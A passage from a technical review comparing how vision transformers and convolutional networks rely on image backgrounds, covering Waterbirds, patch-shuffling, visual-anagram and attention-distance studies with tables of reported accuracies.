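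The fine-tuning was unequal, though. BiT trained for 500 steps (about 53 passes through the data), the smaller ViTs for 1,000 (about 107) and ViT-B/16 for 2,000 (about 214). BiT's learning rate was also a tenth of ViT's. Ghosal and colleagues found that ViT-S/16 kept improving on the exceptions until about the fiftieth pass, long after its average accuracy had levelled off. BiT reached 100% training accuracy in every group, so it wasn't obviously undertrained, but different settings might have changed its score.

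To test the role of attention, they limited how far each patch of the fine-tuned ViT-B/16 could attend. Worst-group accuracy fell steadily as the limit tightened, and at the tightest limit the network failed completely on the smallest group. They concluded that global attention contributes to robustness. But the network had been trained with unrestricted attention, so the limit may simply have damaged it. A network trained with local attention from the start, such as Swin, would be a better test.

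### Eight networks with the same tuning

In *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks*, Zhang, Pang and Mauw (2025) disputed Ghosal and colleagues' comparison, partly because DeiT's pretraining recipe was far more elaborate than BiT's. They tested eight networks with 20 million to 30 million weights, all pretrained on ImageNet-1k, and searched the same range of fine-tuning settings for each. Hiera is a transformer that, like Swin, processes the image in stages of decreasing resolution.

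| Network | Kind | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | CNN | 81.1 | 34.4 |
| BiT-S | CNN | 79.9 | 42.4 |
| ConvNeXt-T | CNN | 83.4 | 47.7 |
| ConvNeXt V2-T | CNN | 84.0 | 51.9 |
| ViT-S | Vision transformer | 80.8 | 43.7 |
| DeiT-S, newer recipe | Vision transformer | 83.7 | 51.5 |
| Swin-T | Vision transformer | 83.7 | 52.1 |
| Hiera-T | Vision transformer | 82.6 | 43.6 |

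The best CNN and the best transformer have nearly the same score. Swin-T scores highest even though its early layers attend only within small windows, so a good result doesn't require global attention in every layer. ViT-S and DeiT-S share an architecture but differ by 7.8 points, which suggests that the pretraining recipe explains the gap. In both families, newer designs and recipes generally do better.

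All these scores are low because Zhang and colleagues trained each network on a random half of the data, which left only 28 waterbirds on land. The privacy attacks they were studying required this split. Starting from the full training set, LaBonte and colleagues reached 81.1% with the base-size ConvNeXt V2, also pretrained on ImageNet-1k. They removed landbirds until there were twice as many landbirds as waterbirds, then sampled both types equally often. Larger ConvNeXt V2 models had higher worst-group accuracy only with suitable class balancing.

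In Ghosal and colleagues' test, ConvNeXt V2, a CNN pretrained on ImageNet-1k, can score slightly higher than the best BiT pretrained on ImageNet-21k, so BiT's scores are not the highest a CNN can reach. Because the training procedures differed, this doesn't show that ConvNeXt V2 is the better architecture.

### Training without exceptions

The few birds on mismatched backgrounds are the only training images on which a network does better by using the bird instead of the scene. Ghosal and colleagues removed increasing shares of the waterbirds on land and retrained ViT-S/16 and BiT-R50x1. Both models got worse, but BiT declined more sharply and was close to chance with 90% of these images gone.

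Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, went further and removed both mismatched groups, so that the background predicted the label perfectly. They also developed AutoBackSwap to break this correlation. A small network, trained on 287 hand-labelled images, separates each bird from its background. A second network fills the hole left by the bird, and the program then pastes birds onto randomly chosen backgrounds to make new training images.

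They ran their main tests with ResNet-50 and repeated them with a ViT. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy followed by average accuracy.

| Training | ResNet-50 | ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with exceptions | 74.9 / 93.6 | 63.1 / 90.1 |
| Ordinary, without exceptions | 33.4 / 68.4 | 21.4 / 62.5 |
| AutoBackSwap, with exceptions | 93.0 / 95.0 | 90.8 / 96.6 |
| AutoBackSwap, without exceptions | 92.2 / 95.1 | 89.8 / 95.6 |

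With ordinary training, ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy was about 12 points higher than the ViT's, whether or not the training set contained exceptions. Ghosal and colleagues found the opposite with large-scale pretraining. When the training set contained exceptions, the ViT's score varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 10.4 points) that the gap may be partly chance. The gap is clearer without exceptions because the runs were much more consistent.

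The ViT was also at a disadvantage because Roder and Schweighofer didn't tune it separately. They chose the settings for ResNet-50 and converted them to the ViT by a general rule, with a different optimiser and a learning rate 100 times lower. The two models' pretraining may also have differed. The baselines are therefore weak evidence that ViTs learn backgrounds more readily.

AutoBackSwap reduced the gap to about 2 points, and the ViT's average accuracy became slightly higher than ResNet-50's. The ViT could evidently learn to recognise the birds, so its low baseline accuracy came from learning the background instead. Once the background no longer predicted the label in the training images, the choice of architecture made little difference.

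By contrast, when Roder and Schweighofer added image mixing (Mixup and CutMix) and random colour changes to ordinary training on data without exceptions, ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy fell from 33.4% to 15.9%. They suspect that these methods strengthen the preference for backgrounds. Moayeri and colleagues suggested a similar explanation for DeiT's low RFS. However, the same augmentation changed the ViT's worst-group accuracy by at most about 3 points in either setting.

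### A digit beside a photograph

When two cues predict the label equally well, the training images don't favour either, so which cue is used depends on the network and how it learns. Pinto and colleagues tested this with artificial images. One half of each image showed a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset and the other a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10. A zero always appeared with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to classify the image.

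They fine-tuned the same 13 models as in their ImageNet-9 test for three passes through the data, and all reached 100% accuracy. They then randomised one half of each image at a time. Twelve of the models scored between 48.1% and 48.8%, about chance, when the digits were random, but still scored at least 99.6% when the photographs were random. BiT, ConvNeXt, ViT-B/16 and Swin had all learned the digit and practically ignored the photograph.

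ViT-L/16 was a slight exception, scoring 52.79% with random digits and 95.66% with random photographs. It probably made some use of the photograph, but still relied mainly on the digit. ViT-B/16 has the same kind of attention and didn't show this effect, so attention alone doesn't explain the exception.

This test shows that self-attention doesn't make a network use all the available cues. It is weaker evidence about backgrounds, because neither half is the background of the other. The networks relied on the simpler half, and in a real photograph the simpler cue may be either the object or the scene. A network that relies on the simpler cue would seem robust when classifying plain digits in front of varied scenes, but dependent on the background when classifying varied birds in front of plain water.

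The two halves also have fixed positions and a sharp border between them, whereas a real object overlaps its background and may share colours and textures with it. And a real background rarely predicts the label perfectly.

### Masking the background early or late

Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2023), in *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models*, compared ConvNeXt with a DINOv2 ViT by removing the background at different stages, which can show where the background starts to influence a network that has learned from it. They trained both networks to identify the 200 species in the original CUB photographs, so the correlations between background and species came from the birds' natural habitats instead of an experimenter's design. They then tested the networks on the same species with Waterbirds backgrounds.

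A separate network marked the bird's outline. Early masking blanks out the background before the image reaches the classifier. Late masking lets the classifier process the whole image and then sets the final features at background positions to zero. The researchers trained either the final layer alone (frozen) or the whole network (fine-tuned). The table gives species accuracy on Waterbirds images, so its figures aren't comparable with the worst-group accuracies above.

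| Network | Masking | Frozen | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | None | 65.96 | 76.20 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Late | 77.95 | 78.42 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Early | 80.10 | 87.01 |
| ViT-B | None | 76.55 | 68.36 |
| ViT-B | Late | 76.55 | 74.76 |
| ViT-B | Early | 86.93 | 88.81 |

Early masking worked best for both networks. Late masking helped the frozen ConvNeXt by 12 points but didn't help the frozen ViT. Aniraj and colleagues attribute ConvNeXt's gain to convolution, which keeps features close to the image regions they describe. In a ViT, self-attention can spread background information to the tokens that cover the bird, where a late mask can't remove it.

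However, the ViT result depends on which tokens the classification layer uses. The versions in the table combine the class token with the average of the patch tokens. When a fine-tuned ViT used only the patch tokens, late masking raised accuracy from 67.74% to 84.50%. The patch tokens must therefore keep enough local information for late masking to work.

Background information also spreads within ConvNeXt. Masking the fine-tuned ConvNeXt-B one stage earlier raised its accuracy only from 78.42% to 80.04%, well below the 87.01% for early masking, so most of the background's influence had already entered the features by that stage.

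Without masking, the ViT beat the ConvNeXt by 10.6 points when both were frozen, but the ConvNeXt beat the ViT by 7.8 points when both were fine-tuned. Fine-tuning slightly improved both networks on the original photographs, so ordinary test accuracy did not reveal that the ViT had become more dependent on the background. Pretraining and input size, as well as architecture, could explain the difference, because the ViT had DINOv2 pretraining and 518-pixel inputs, while the ConvNeXt had ImageNet pretraining and 224-pixel inputs.

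### Architecture or inherited features

Training a linear classifier on a frozen network shows how much of a Waterbirds score comes from pretraining, because the biased images can't change the network's features. Rammohan and colleagues did this with DINOv2. Worst-group accuracy was 72.7% for the small ViT and 92.8% for the largest, which has 1.1 billion weights. The largest frozen model did better than Ghosal and colleagues' best fine-tuned ViT.

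When Rammohan and colleagues instead trained the final layer on an equal number of images from each group, the small ViT's score rose from 72.7% to 90.4%. The features were already good enough to recognise the birds on either background, but the ordinary classifier had given too much weight to the scene. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) likewise found that networks that did poorly on the exceptions had still learned good features of the objects. A low worst-group accuracy can therefore result more from the last layer than from the architecture beneath it.

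Retraining the last layer on balanced groups gives a better measure of the features themselves. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) used this method and found that the choice of pretraining had a very large effect on feature quality. Networks with higher accuracy on ordinary test images also had higher worst-group accuracy after retraining.

Transformers with different pretraining vary widely even within one study. In *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, the lowest group accuracy was 50.7% for CLIP, 73.3% for DeiT, 80.0% for DINO, 83.4% for Swin and 96.7% for DINOv2. All except Swin use essentially the ViT design, yet their accuracies span 46 points, far more than the 8.8 points between the best ViT and the best BiT.

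Vision transformers and convolutional networks can have very similar worst-group accuracy when their type of pretraining is similar. CLIP models can classify birds without training on Waterbirds, by matching each image to written class names. A CLIP ViT-L/14 had a worst-group accuracy of 46.9% in Rammohan and colleagues' test, and a CLIP ConvNeXt had 47.2% in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026). The similarity may be partly due to chance, because a larger CLIP transformer scored only 31.5% in Roder and Schweighofer's test.

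Results from fine-tuning on Waterbirds therefore seem to reflect pretraining and training settings more than architecture. ResNet-50 alone scored 34.4%, 60.0% and 74.9% in three of the studies above, all with ordinary training. The best evidence for an effect of architecture is ViT's lead over BiT after ImageNet-21k pretraining, but unequal fine-tuning weakens that evidence, and the comparison didn't include ConvNeXt.

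Training CNNs and transformers from random weights would remove the features inherited from pretraining, but Waterbirds is too small for this. Zhang and colleagues note that without pretraining, networks fail to learn features that generalise. A fair test would need a much larger biased dataset, or both kinds of network pretrained on the same images with equally well-tuned recipes.

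## Shuffling the patches of an image

ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds put an object on a different background. Shuffling keeps the background but rearranges the whole image. Researchers cut a photograph into a grid of square tiles and put them back in random order. If the photograph shows a tractor in a field, the tiles still contain tyre tread, red paint, soil and sky, but the tractor has lost its outline and the sky may be below the soil.

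A network that still outputs "tractor" after shuffling didn't need the tractor's outline or the layout of the scene. It may have recognised the tread, which belongs to the object, or the soil, which belongs to the background. Shuffling leaves both in the image, so it measures how much a network depends on arrangement but can't separate reliance on the object from reliance on the background. Shuffling only the background patches would come closer to testing background reliance, but the studies below shuffled the whole image.

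The results are still relevant because a single patch is often enough to recognise grass, water or snow. A network that classifies well from shuffled patches may be able to use such backgrounds as evidence.

### Why the same shuffle affects the two families differently

On a 224-pixel image, 16-pixel tiles exactly match a ViT's usual 14×14 grid of 196 patches. Let x_i be the pixel values of patch i, E the learned matrix that converts them into a token, and p_i the position embedding for location i. The token at location i is normally Ex_i + p_i. If the shuffle moves patch π(i) to location i, the token becomes

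$$E x_{\pi(i)} + p_i$$

Self-attention uses the contents of the tokens and ignores their order. Shuffling the position embeddings instead of the patches would therefore give the same output, as Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation*. Every patch reaches the network undamaged, but with the wrong position embedding.

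Tiles of 32 or 112 pixels also align with the patches, because both widths are multiples of 16. Shuffling them moves the patches in blocks, so many patches keep their neighbours. An 8×8 grid doesn't align, because its tiles are 28 pixels wide and their borders cut through 6 of the 14 columns and 6 of the 14 rows of patches. Only the 64 patches where the 8 uncut columns and 8 uncut rows cross contain material from a single tile. The other 132 mix pieces of two or four tiles, so the shuffle changes what the patches contain as well as where they are.

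A CNN's filters slide across every tile border, so shuffling introduces new edges into their input whichever grid the researcher chooses. With 16-pixel tiles, a 3×3 filter in the first layer overlaps a border at about 23% of its positions. After eight such layers, the theoretical receptive field is 17 pixels wide, too large to fit inside a tile. These borders resemble the sharp edges that disrupted ResNet-50 in the masking tests.

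An aligned shuffle therefore tests only the use of position in a ViT, but in a CNN it also tests tolerance of artificial edges. ConvNeXt is a partial exception. Its first layer processes separate 4-pixel squares, which tiles of 16, 28 or 56 pixels don't cut through, but its later 7×7 filters still cross the tile borders.

### Results for older and newer networks

Naseer and colleagues divided ImageNet validation photographs into grids of tiles, shuffled the tiles within each photograph, and found that DeiT models kept more of their accuracy than ResNet-50. DeiT's accuracy was highest when the grid had 196 tiles, the number of patches it was trained on, so part of its tolerance is explained by the tiles lining up with its patches.

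Naseer and colleagues also tested a transformer without position embeddings. It classified ordinary photographs reasonably well and tolerated shuffling better than the version with embeddings. Aligned shuffles can't affect such a network, so its accuracy on ordinary photographs is more informative. A transformer can evidently classify many images without any record of where the patches were. They concluded that position embeddings add only limited information about structure, and attributed the tolerance to self-attention, which adjusts to the content of each image.

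Malik and colleagues included stronger CNNs and used the same 5,000 easy photographs as in their masking tests. The table gives top-1 accuracy for the square grids and the width of each tile on a 224-pixel image.

| Network | Unmodified | 4 tiles (112 pixels) | 16 tiles (56 pixels) | 64 tiles (28 pixels) | 256 tiles (14 pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 96.70 | 90.79 | 67.09 | 10.93 | 1.07 |
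| ConvNeXt-T | 97.24 | 95.62 | 89.99 | 63.33 | 7.57 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 97.84 | 96.69 | 93.05 | 69.44 | 8.02 |
| ViT-S | 96.08 | 92.88 | 81.22 | 45.21 | 3.14 |
| ViT-B | 97.54 | 95.18 | 87.88 | 55.52 | 5.00 |
| Swin-T | 97.24 | 95.41 | 90.69 | 76.60 | 25.79 |
| Swin-B | 97.60 | 96.31 | 92.77 | 80.10 | 21.08 |

ResNet-50 scored lowest on every grid, which agrees with Naseer and colleagues' result. But ConvNeXt, also a CNN, did better than the ViT of similar size on all four grids, and ConvNeXt-B matched Swin-B with 4 and 16 tiles, so tolerance of shuffling doesn't separate the CNNs from the transformers.

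The choice of grids put ViT at a disadvantage because tile borders cut through 52 of its 196 patches with 16 tiles, 132 with 64 tiles and all of them with 256 tiles. This misalignment can't be the whole explanation, though, because the 4-tile grid cuts no patches and ViT-B still scored slightly lower than ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B.

The 64-tile grid, however, happens to suit Swin, because its first attention windows are 28 pixels wide, the same as the tiles. In the early layers with unshifted windows, each window contains exactly one tile. This may explain some of Swin-B's 10.7-point lead over ConvNeXt-B, although Malik and colleagues didn't test it. Self-attention isn't necessary for a high score on this grid, since VMamba-B, the sequence-reading network from the masking tests, scored 80.79% without it.

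### How training changes the result

Changing only the training can make a CNN far more tolerant of shuffling. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, compared two ResNet-50s, one trained with basic augmentation and the other with a modern recipe. They also tested ten other networks and 20 people. The 800 test photographs covered 16 everyday categories, and the people saw each image for a fifth of a second.

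The researchers removed one kind of information at a time. A 3×3 shuffle disrupted the overall shape of the object, and a 6×6 shuffle also broke up its parts. A smoothing filter removed fine surface detail but kept most edges, and converting the image to grayscale removed colour. The table gives the percentage of the original accuracy that remained after each change.

| | Weights (millions) | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Grayscale |
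|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 25.6 | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 25.6 | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXt | 28.6 | 93.8 | 60.6 | 91.0 | 96.1 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 28.6 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| ViT | 86.6 | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| DeiT | 86.6 | 93.8 | 73.0 | 92.6 | 96.9 |
| Swin | 87.8 | 92.4 | 71.3 | 90.6 | 94.1 |
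| CLIP ViT | 86.6 | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Modern training raised ResNet-50's score on the 6×6 shuffle from 27.6% to 61.8%, almost level with ViT. Comparing DeiT with an ordinary ResNet-50 therefore overstates the effect of architecture. However, training doesn't explain all the differences between models. EfficientNet and MobileNetV3, two pretrained CNNs that Burgert and colleagues took from a model library, kept only 24.0% and 21.7%.

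DeiT and Swin still led the two ConvNeXts by about 7 to 12 points on the 6×6 shuffle, but DeiT and Swin have three times as many weights. The scoring rule may also matter. An answer counted only if the network gave the right category a probability above 0.5, which penalises networks that rank the right category first with a lower probability. When the researchers took the most probable category as the answer instead, ConvNeXt V2's score rose from 64.7% to 74.8%. They found similar patterns of reliance under both rules, but this 10-point rise is as large as the gap between the families.

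Burgert and colleagues concluded that CNNs depend mainly on local shape, because the basic ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy from the 6×6 shuffle than from the smoothing. They acknowledge that the tile borders may affect a network, and that augmentation which hides parts of an image may prepare the network for shuffling. Some of ResNet-50's improvement could therefore come from familiarity with artificial edges. The smoothing filter adds no such borders, and it blurs background textures such as grass. ConvNeXt, ViT, DeiT and Swin all lost 7% to 10% of their accuracy when images were smoothed, with no clear difference between the families.

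The class of object also matters. In a separate test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, ResNet-50 relied unusually little on local shape for classes such as corn, zebra, spider's web and stone wall. Each has a repeated pattern that a single tile can show. A single tile could also show a repeated pattern in a background, but Burgert and colleagues didn't test backgrounds separately.

A small change in augmentation can affect a transformer too. *TransMix* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2021) modifies CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another and divides the label between the two images by area. In CutMix, the pasted image's label gets a share even if the rectangle contains only background. TransMix uses the attention from the class token to the patches to set each label's share, so a region that receives little attention counts for less. In practice, it averages this share with the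 area-based one.

DeiT-S averaged 62.8% accuracy over several shuffle grids when trained with TransMix and 58.4% when trained without it. On ordinary photographs the gain was only 0.9 points, so most of the 4.4-point difference came from better tolerance of shuffling. With TransMix, boxes drawn from DeiT's attention map also overlapped more with the labelled object (44.4%, up from 34.9%). This suggests that the network attends more to the object, but the researchers ran no test with changed backgrounds, and the shuffling gain could come from the object or the background.

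Training can also remove DeiT's advantage. Naseer and colleagues repeated the shuffling test with networks trained on the painting-style version of ImageNet. The DeiTs were no more tolerant of shuffling than a ResNet-50 trained on the same images, and sometimes less so, which shows that self-attention doesn't guarantee tolerance. However, these DeiTs were trained without augmentation and were much less accurate on ordinary photographs, so the change of texture may not be the only cause.

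### Global reach and the use of layout

Researchers often explain the robustness of transformers by saying that attention captures global structure. This could mean that attention gathers information from the whole image, or that it uses the arrangement of the parts. A network can combine information about tread in one corner and soil in another without using their positions.

Qin and colleagues tested whether ViTs use the arrangement of an image's parts. They shuffled the tiles of an image, rotated each tile separately, or replaced the centre of the image with patches from around its edge. They found most of the resulting images hard to recognise by eye, but ViTs still classified many of them correctly, often with high confidence.

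They most closely examined a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21k. Its accuracy was 84.1% on ordinary photographs and 57.8% when they shuffled 32-pixel tiles, which align with the model's patches. An image at the 384-pixel size used for fine-tuning has 144 of these tiles. The ViT therefore used the layout for some images, but it kept more than two-thirds of its accuracy when the tiles were shuffled.

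With 24-pixel tiles, which don't align with the ViT's patches, the ViT scored 32.9% and a comparable CNN 9.2%. Qin and colleagues suggest that the ViT's separate patches partly explain its tolerance of shuffling, since its score fell so far when the tiles no longer matched them. But the 24-pixel tiles are also smaller, with 256 to an image instead of 144, so the score would probably have fallen somewhat even if the tiles had aligned.

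Replacing the centre comes closest to a background test, because the object is often in the middle of a photograph and patches from the edge usually contain more background. A model that still answers correctly may be using the background, as in the masking tests. It may also be using parts of the object that reach the edge, because Qin and colleagues chose the patches by location, not by the object's outline.

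They then trained a ViT-B/16 only on shuffled images. It scored 79.1% on ordinary photographs, about 5 points below normal training, so local features were enough to classify most of the standard test images. But its accuracy fell by 17 points on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes. Features that survive shuffling are therefore less reliable when the style of the images changes.

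If a network relies too much on these features, training it to ignore them should help. Qin and colleagues added a second term to the training loss, the quantity that training reduces:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{original}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{transformed}}$$

The first term rewards correct labels on the original images. One version of the second term rewards equal probabilities for all classes on the transformed images, and another rewards predictions that differ from those on the originals. λ sets the weight of the second term. The researchers call the method negative augmentation because the network learns not to recognise the transformed images.

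The method reduced accuracy on transformed images almost to chance, as intended. With ImageNet-21k pretraining, using shuffled images and the second version of the term raised accuracy from 38.7% to 39.6% on ImageNet-R and from 28.7% to 29.7% on ImageNet-A. These gains were larger than the variation between training runs, and a larger batch size didn't explain them. But they were small compared with the 17-point loss from training only on shuffled images. Most of a normally trained ViT's remaining errors on these sets must have other causes.

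CNNs can also do well without using layout. BagNet, which Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge introduced in 2019, is a modified ResNet whose units each respond only to a small square of the image. It scores each square separately and averages the scores, so its output doesn't depend on how the squares are arranged. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) lists BagNet's ImageNet accuracy as 41.38% with squares 9 pixels wide, 55.08% with 17 pixels and 61.28% with 33 pixels. A 33-pixel square covers about 2% of a 224-pixel image.

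BagNet shows that many ImageNet photographs contain enough local evidence, whether on the object or in the background, to identify the class. This makes ViT's accuracy on shuffled images less surprising, because both kinds of network can learn from the same evidence.

Shuffling could sharply lower BagNet's accuracy even though BagNet can't use the layout of an image. If the tiles are 28 pixels wide, every 33-pixel square that BagNet processes contains a border between tiles. ResNet-50's low scores on fine grids therefore don't prove that it relies on layout more than a transformer does.

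### Visual anagrams

Much of the evidence that transformers use shape more than CNNs comes from cue-conflict images, which Robert Geirhos and colleagues introduced. These combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Researchers count how often a network classifies the images by shape rather than texture. Naseer and colleagues found that DeiT-S did so more often than ResNet-50.

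Burgert and colleagues point out that the borrowed texture usually covers the background as well as the object. When Doshi and colleagues removed it from the background and kept it on the object, shape scores rose substantially across 86 networks. Some of the apparent preference for texture is therefore a response to the background. The shape score is also relative, so a network can raise it just by getting worse at recognising texture.

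Doshi and colleagues designed a test that requires the network to use the arrangement of the patches. They made an image generator that turns random noise into a picture step by step follow two descriptions at once. The resulting 16 squares form, for example, a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. The researchers specified simple black paint on a gray background, so the pictures contain no field or forest to suggest the animal.

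The test has 72 such pairs from nine kinds of animal. A network solves a pair only if it classifies both pictures correctly, and its configural shape score (CSS) is the percentage of pairs it solves. Random guessing would score about 1.2% (1/9 × 1/9). The number of pairs in the table is calculated from the reported scores.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | CSS | Pairs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 33-pixel squares | 61.28 | 5.5 | 4 |
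| ResNet-50 | – | 16.67 | 12 |
| ViT-B/16, supervised | 76.35 | 23.61 | 17 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 84.1 | 61.11 | 44 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 74.96 | 77.78 | 56 |

The supervised ViT solved only five more pairs than ResNet-50, a difference that could be due to chance in such a small test. SigLIP, which was trained to match images with text, solved 56 pairs, while the supervised ViT solved 17. Both are ViT-B/16 models with almost the same ImageNet accuracy, so training must account for most of the difference. All the networks trained with text that Doshi and colleagues list are transformers, so we can't tell from this test whether a CNN would gain as much from such training.

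BagNet's low score suggests that features at the joins between squares aren't enough to solve the pairs. But the match within each pair isn't perfect, because the researchers cropped the pictures from 256 to 224 pixels. This removes a quarter of the width of squares at the left and right edges and a quarter of the height of those at the top and bottom, so a square that moves from the edge to the centre shows more in one picture than in the other.

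To find out whether distant patches matter, Doshi and colleagues restricted attention in one layer of DINOv2 at a time. CSS fell sharply, especially in the middle layers, when each patch could attend only to patches within a distance of one or two, but it hardly changed when each patch could attend only to patches beyond that distance. The supervised ViT-B/16 depended less on long-range attention.

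The two restrictions remove very different numbers of patches, though. DINOv2 divides the image into 256 patches, and at most 13 of them lie within a distance of two, counting the patch itself. The local condition therefore cuts each patch off from at least 243 patches, while the distant condition cuts it off from at most 13. The damage in the local condition may be partly due to the number of patches lost. A fairer test would keep the same number of patches in both conditions.

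Doshi and colleagues also found that, across the 86 networks, a measure of foreground preference on ImageNet-9 had a correlation of 0.76 with CSS and 0.32 with the cue-conflict score. Networks that recognise the arrangement of an object's parts thus tend to rely more on the object. But CSS also had a correlation of 0.81 with robustness to noise, so better general training could improve CSS, foreground preference and robustness.

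The link may not hold for every measure of background reliance either. In Aniraj and colleagues' results, DINOv2 ViT-B had a larger BG-Gap than a supervised ViT-B, even though DINOv2 did much better on the anagrams.

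## What the networks' internal features show

A ViT can combine any two patches of an image in its first layer, but a trained ViT may not do so, and the result may not affect the label. Tests with altered images measure only a network's output. To trace what happens before that, researchers measure attention weights, look for images that activate single units, and train small classifiers on the network's internal features.

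### Attention distance

Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced attention distance, which measures how far a head reaches. Let A_ij be the weight that patch i gives to patch j, and d(i, j) the distance between the two patches. For an image with N patches, the head's attention distance is

$$D=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}A_{ij}\,d(i,j)$$

If every patch attends only to itself, the mean attention distance is zero. If every patch gives half its attention weight to itself and half to a patch 112 pixels away, the distance is 56 pixels.

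Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, measured the average distance over which each attention head attends, using 5,000 images and ViTs pretrained on JFT-300M. In the lowest layers, some heads attended mostly to nearby patches and others to distant ones. In the highest layers, all heads attended over long distances. Early ResNet layers have no equivalent of the long-range heads.

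The long-range heads also compute different features. Raghu and colleagues compared groups of heads from the first ViT block with early ResNet layers, using a score for how similarly two sets of features represent the same images. The most local heads were the most similar to the ResNet layers, and similarity fell steadily as the heads attended over longer distances. This is good evidence that ViTs and ResNets process images differently from the earliest layers. It doesn't show that the extra information comes from the background, since a long-range head may also connect two ends of a large object.

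The mix of local and long-range heads depended on pretraining. When Raghu and colleagues trained the larger models, ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14, on ImageNet-1k alone, the lowest layers didn't learn to attend locally, and both models were much less accurate. The smaller ViT-B/32 did learn local heads from ImageNet-1k, so the amount of data a ViT needs for this seems to depend on its size. The larger models attended to distant patches even without JFT-300M, and pretraining on it taught them to attend to nearby patches as well. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that local heads were less pronounced in hybrid models that process the image with a ResNet first, which suggests that these heads serve a similar function to early convolutions.

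Augmentation can have a similar effect to more data. In *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026) trained a small ViT from random weights on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 small training images in 100 classes. They tried every combination of three methods: CutMix, AutoAugment (automatically chosen changes of colour and geometry) and label smoothing, which makes the target labels slightly less certain. The table gives the shortest attention distance among the network's 64 heads, as a fraction of the longest possible distance.

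| Training | Shortest attention distance | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips only | 0.316 | 48.53 |
| With label smoothing | 0.315 | 49.19 |
| With AutoAugment | 0.254 | 55.22 |
| With CutMix | 0.021 | 55.12 |
| With AutoAugment and label smoothing | 0.210 | 55.60 |
| With all three | 0.008 | 63.38 |

On this network's 8×8 grid, a head that gave every patch equal weight would have an attention distance of about 0.42. Without CutMix, even the most local head had at least half that distance. With CutMix, at least one head attended almost entirely to each patch itself or its immediate neighbours. Santiago Toledo and Martínez suggest that CutMix has this effect because it makes the network classify images from partial regions. CutMix and AutoAugment raised accuracy by almost the same amount, so better accuracy alone doesn't explain the change in attention.

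The network had only 2.4 million weights, and the researchers trained each version once. The full set of methods also had a much smaller effect on two other datasets. It lowered the shortest distance from 0.317 to 0.199 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.301 to 0.244 on Tiny-ImageNet, where colour changes replaced AutoAugment. Still, the result matters for comparisons between ViT and DeiT, because DeiT's recipe includes CutMix and the original ViT's doesn't.

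Attention distance also depends on the training objective. *Teaching Matters* (2022) compares ViTs trained with labels, with captions and without either. In models trained with labels, CLIP, DINO or MoCo, the last layers had only long-range attention heads. In MAE and BEiT, which learn by reconstructing hidden parts of images, the heads in those layers had a wide range of attention distances.

Attention distance also only partly measures what a head contributes. The head multiplies each patch's value vector by its attention weight, so a distant patch with a large weight but a small value vector adds little. And the measure covers only attention between patches, whereas a standard ViT predicts the label from the class token.

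### Large filters and small windows

A convolutional network can combine near and distant information in its early layers if its filters are large enough. Chen and colleagues adapted attention distance to RepLKNet. For each filter, they averaged the distance from the centre to every position, weighting each position by the absolute value of its filter weight. Some filters in the first layers had most of their weight near the centre, while others spread it widely. Deeper layers were more global. Raghu and colleagues found the same pattern in well-trained ViTs.

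Attention distance varies with the image, so researchers have to average it over many images, whereas the distance for RepLKNet is calculated from fixed filter weights and doesn't depend on the image. The RepLKNet distance shows how far a filter can gather information, but even a filter with large outer weights will pick up little from a blank sky. The numbers from the two studies therefore aren't directly comparable, although the similar trend suggests that self-attention isn't necessary for mixing local and global information in early layers.

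Swin is the opposite case because it uses self-attention but has a short reach in its early layers. Two patches in the same early window have centres at most 34 pixels apart, compared with 294 pixels in a ViT with 16-pixel patches and a 224-pixel input. If global attention in the early layers strongly affected background reliance, Swin should differ from ViT, and RepLKNet should resemble ViT more than Swin does.

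The ImageNet-9 results don't show such a pattern, because Pinto and colleagues' ViT and Swin models and Chen and colleagues' RepLKNet all had BG-Gaps of 4.0 to 4.5 points. These networks also differ in training and accuracy, which could hide an effect of early reach, but the results show no sign of a large one.

### Units that respond to the background

Ghiasi and colleagues examined what single units in a ViT respond to. They started from an image of random noise and changed it step by step to increase one unit's total activation over all patches. They then found the real photographs that activated the same unit most strongly and mapped the patches where it was active.

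This method worked poorly on the queries, keys and values of self-attention, where it mostly produced fine-grained patterns with no clear meaning. It worked much better on the small network that processes each token after attention. In ViT-B/16, this network temporarily expands a token from 768 numbers to 3,072. Ghiasi and colleagues suspect that the extra space lets the ViT represent features in separate units, whereas a unit in a smaller space has to represent several.

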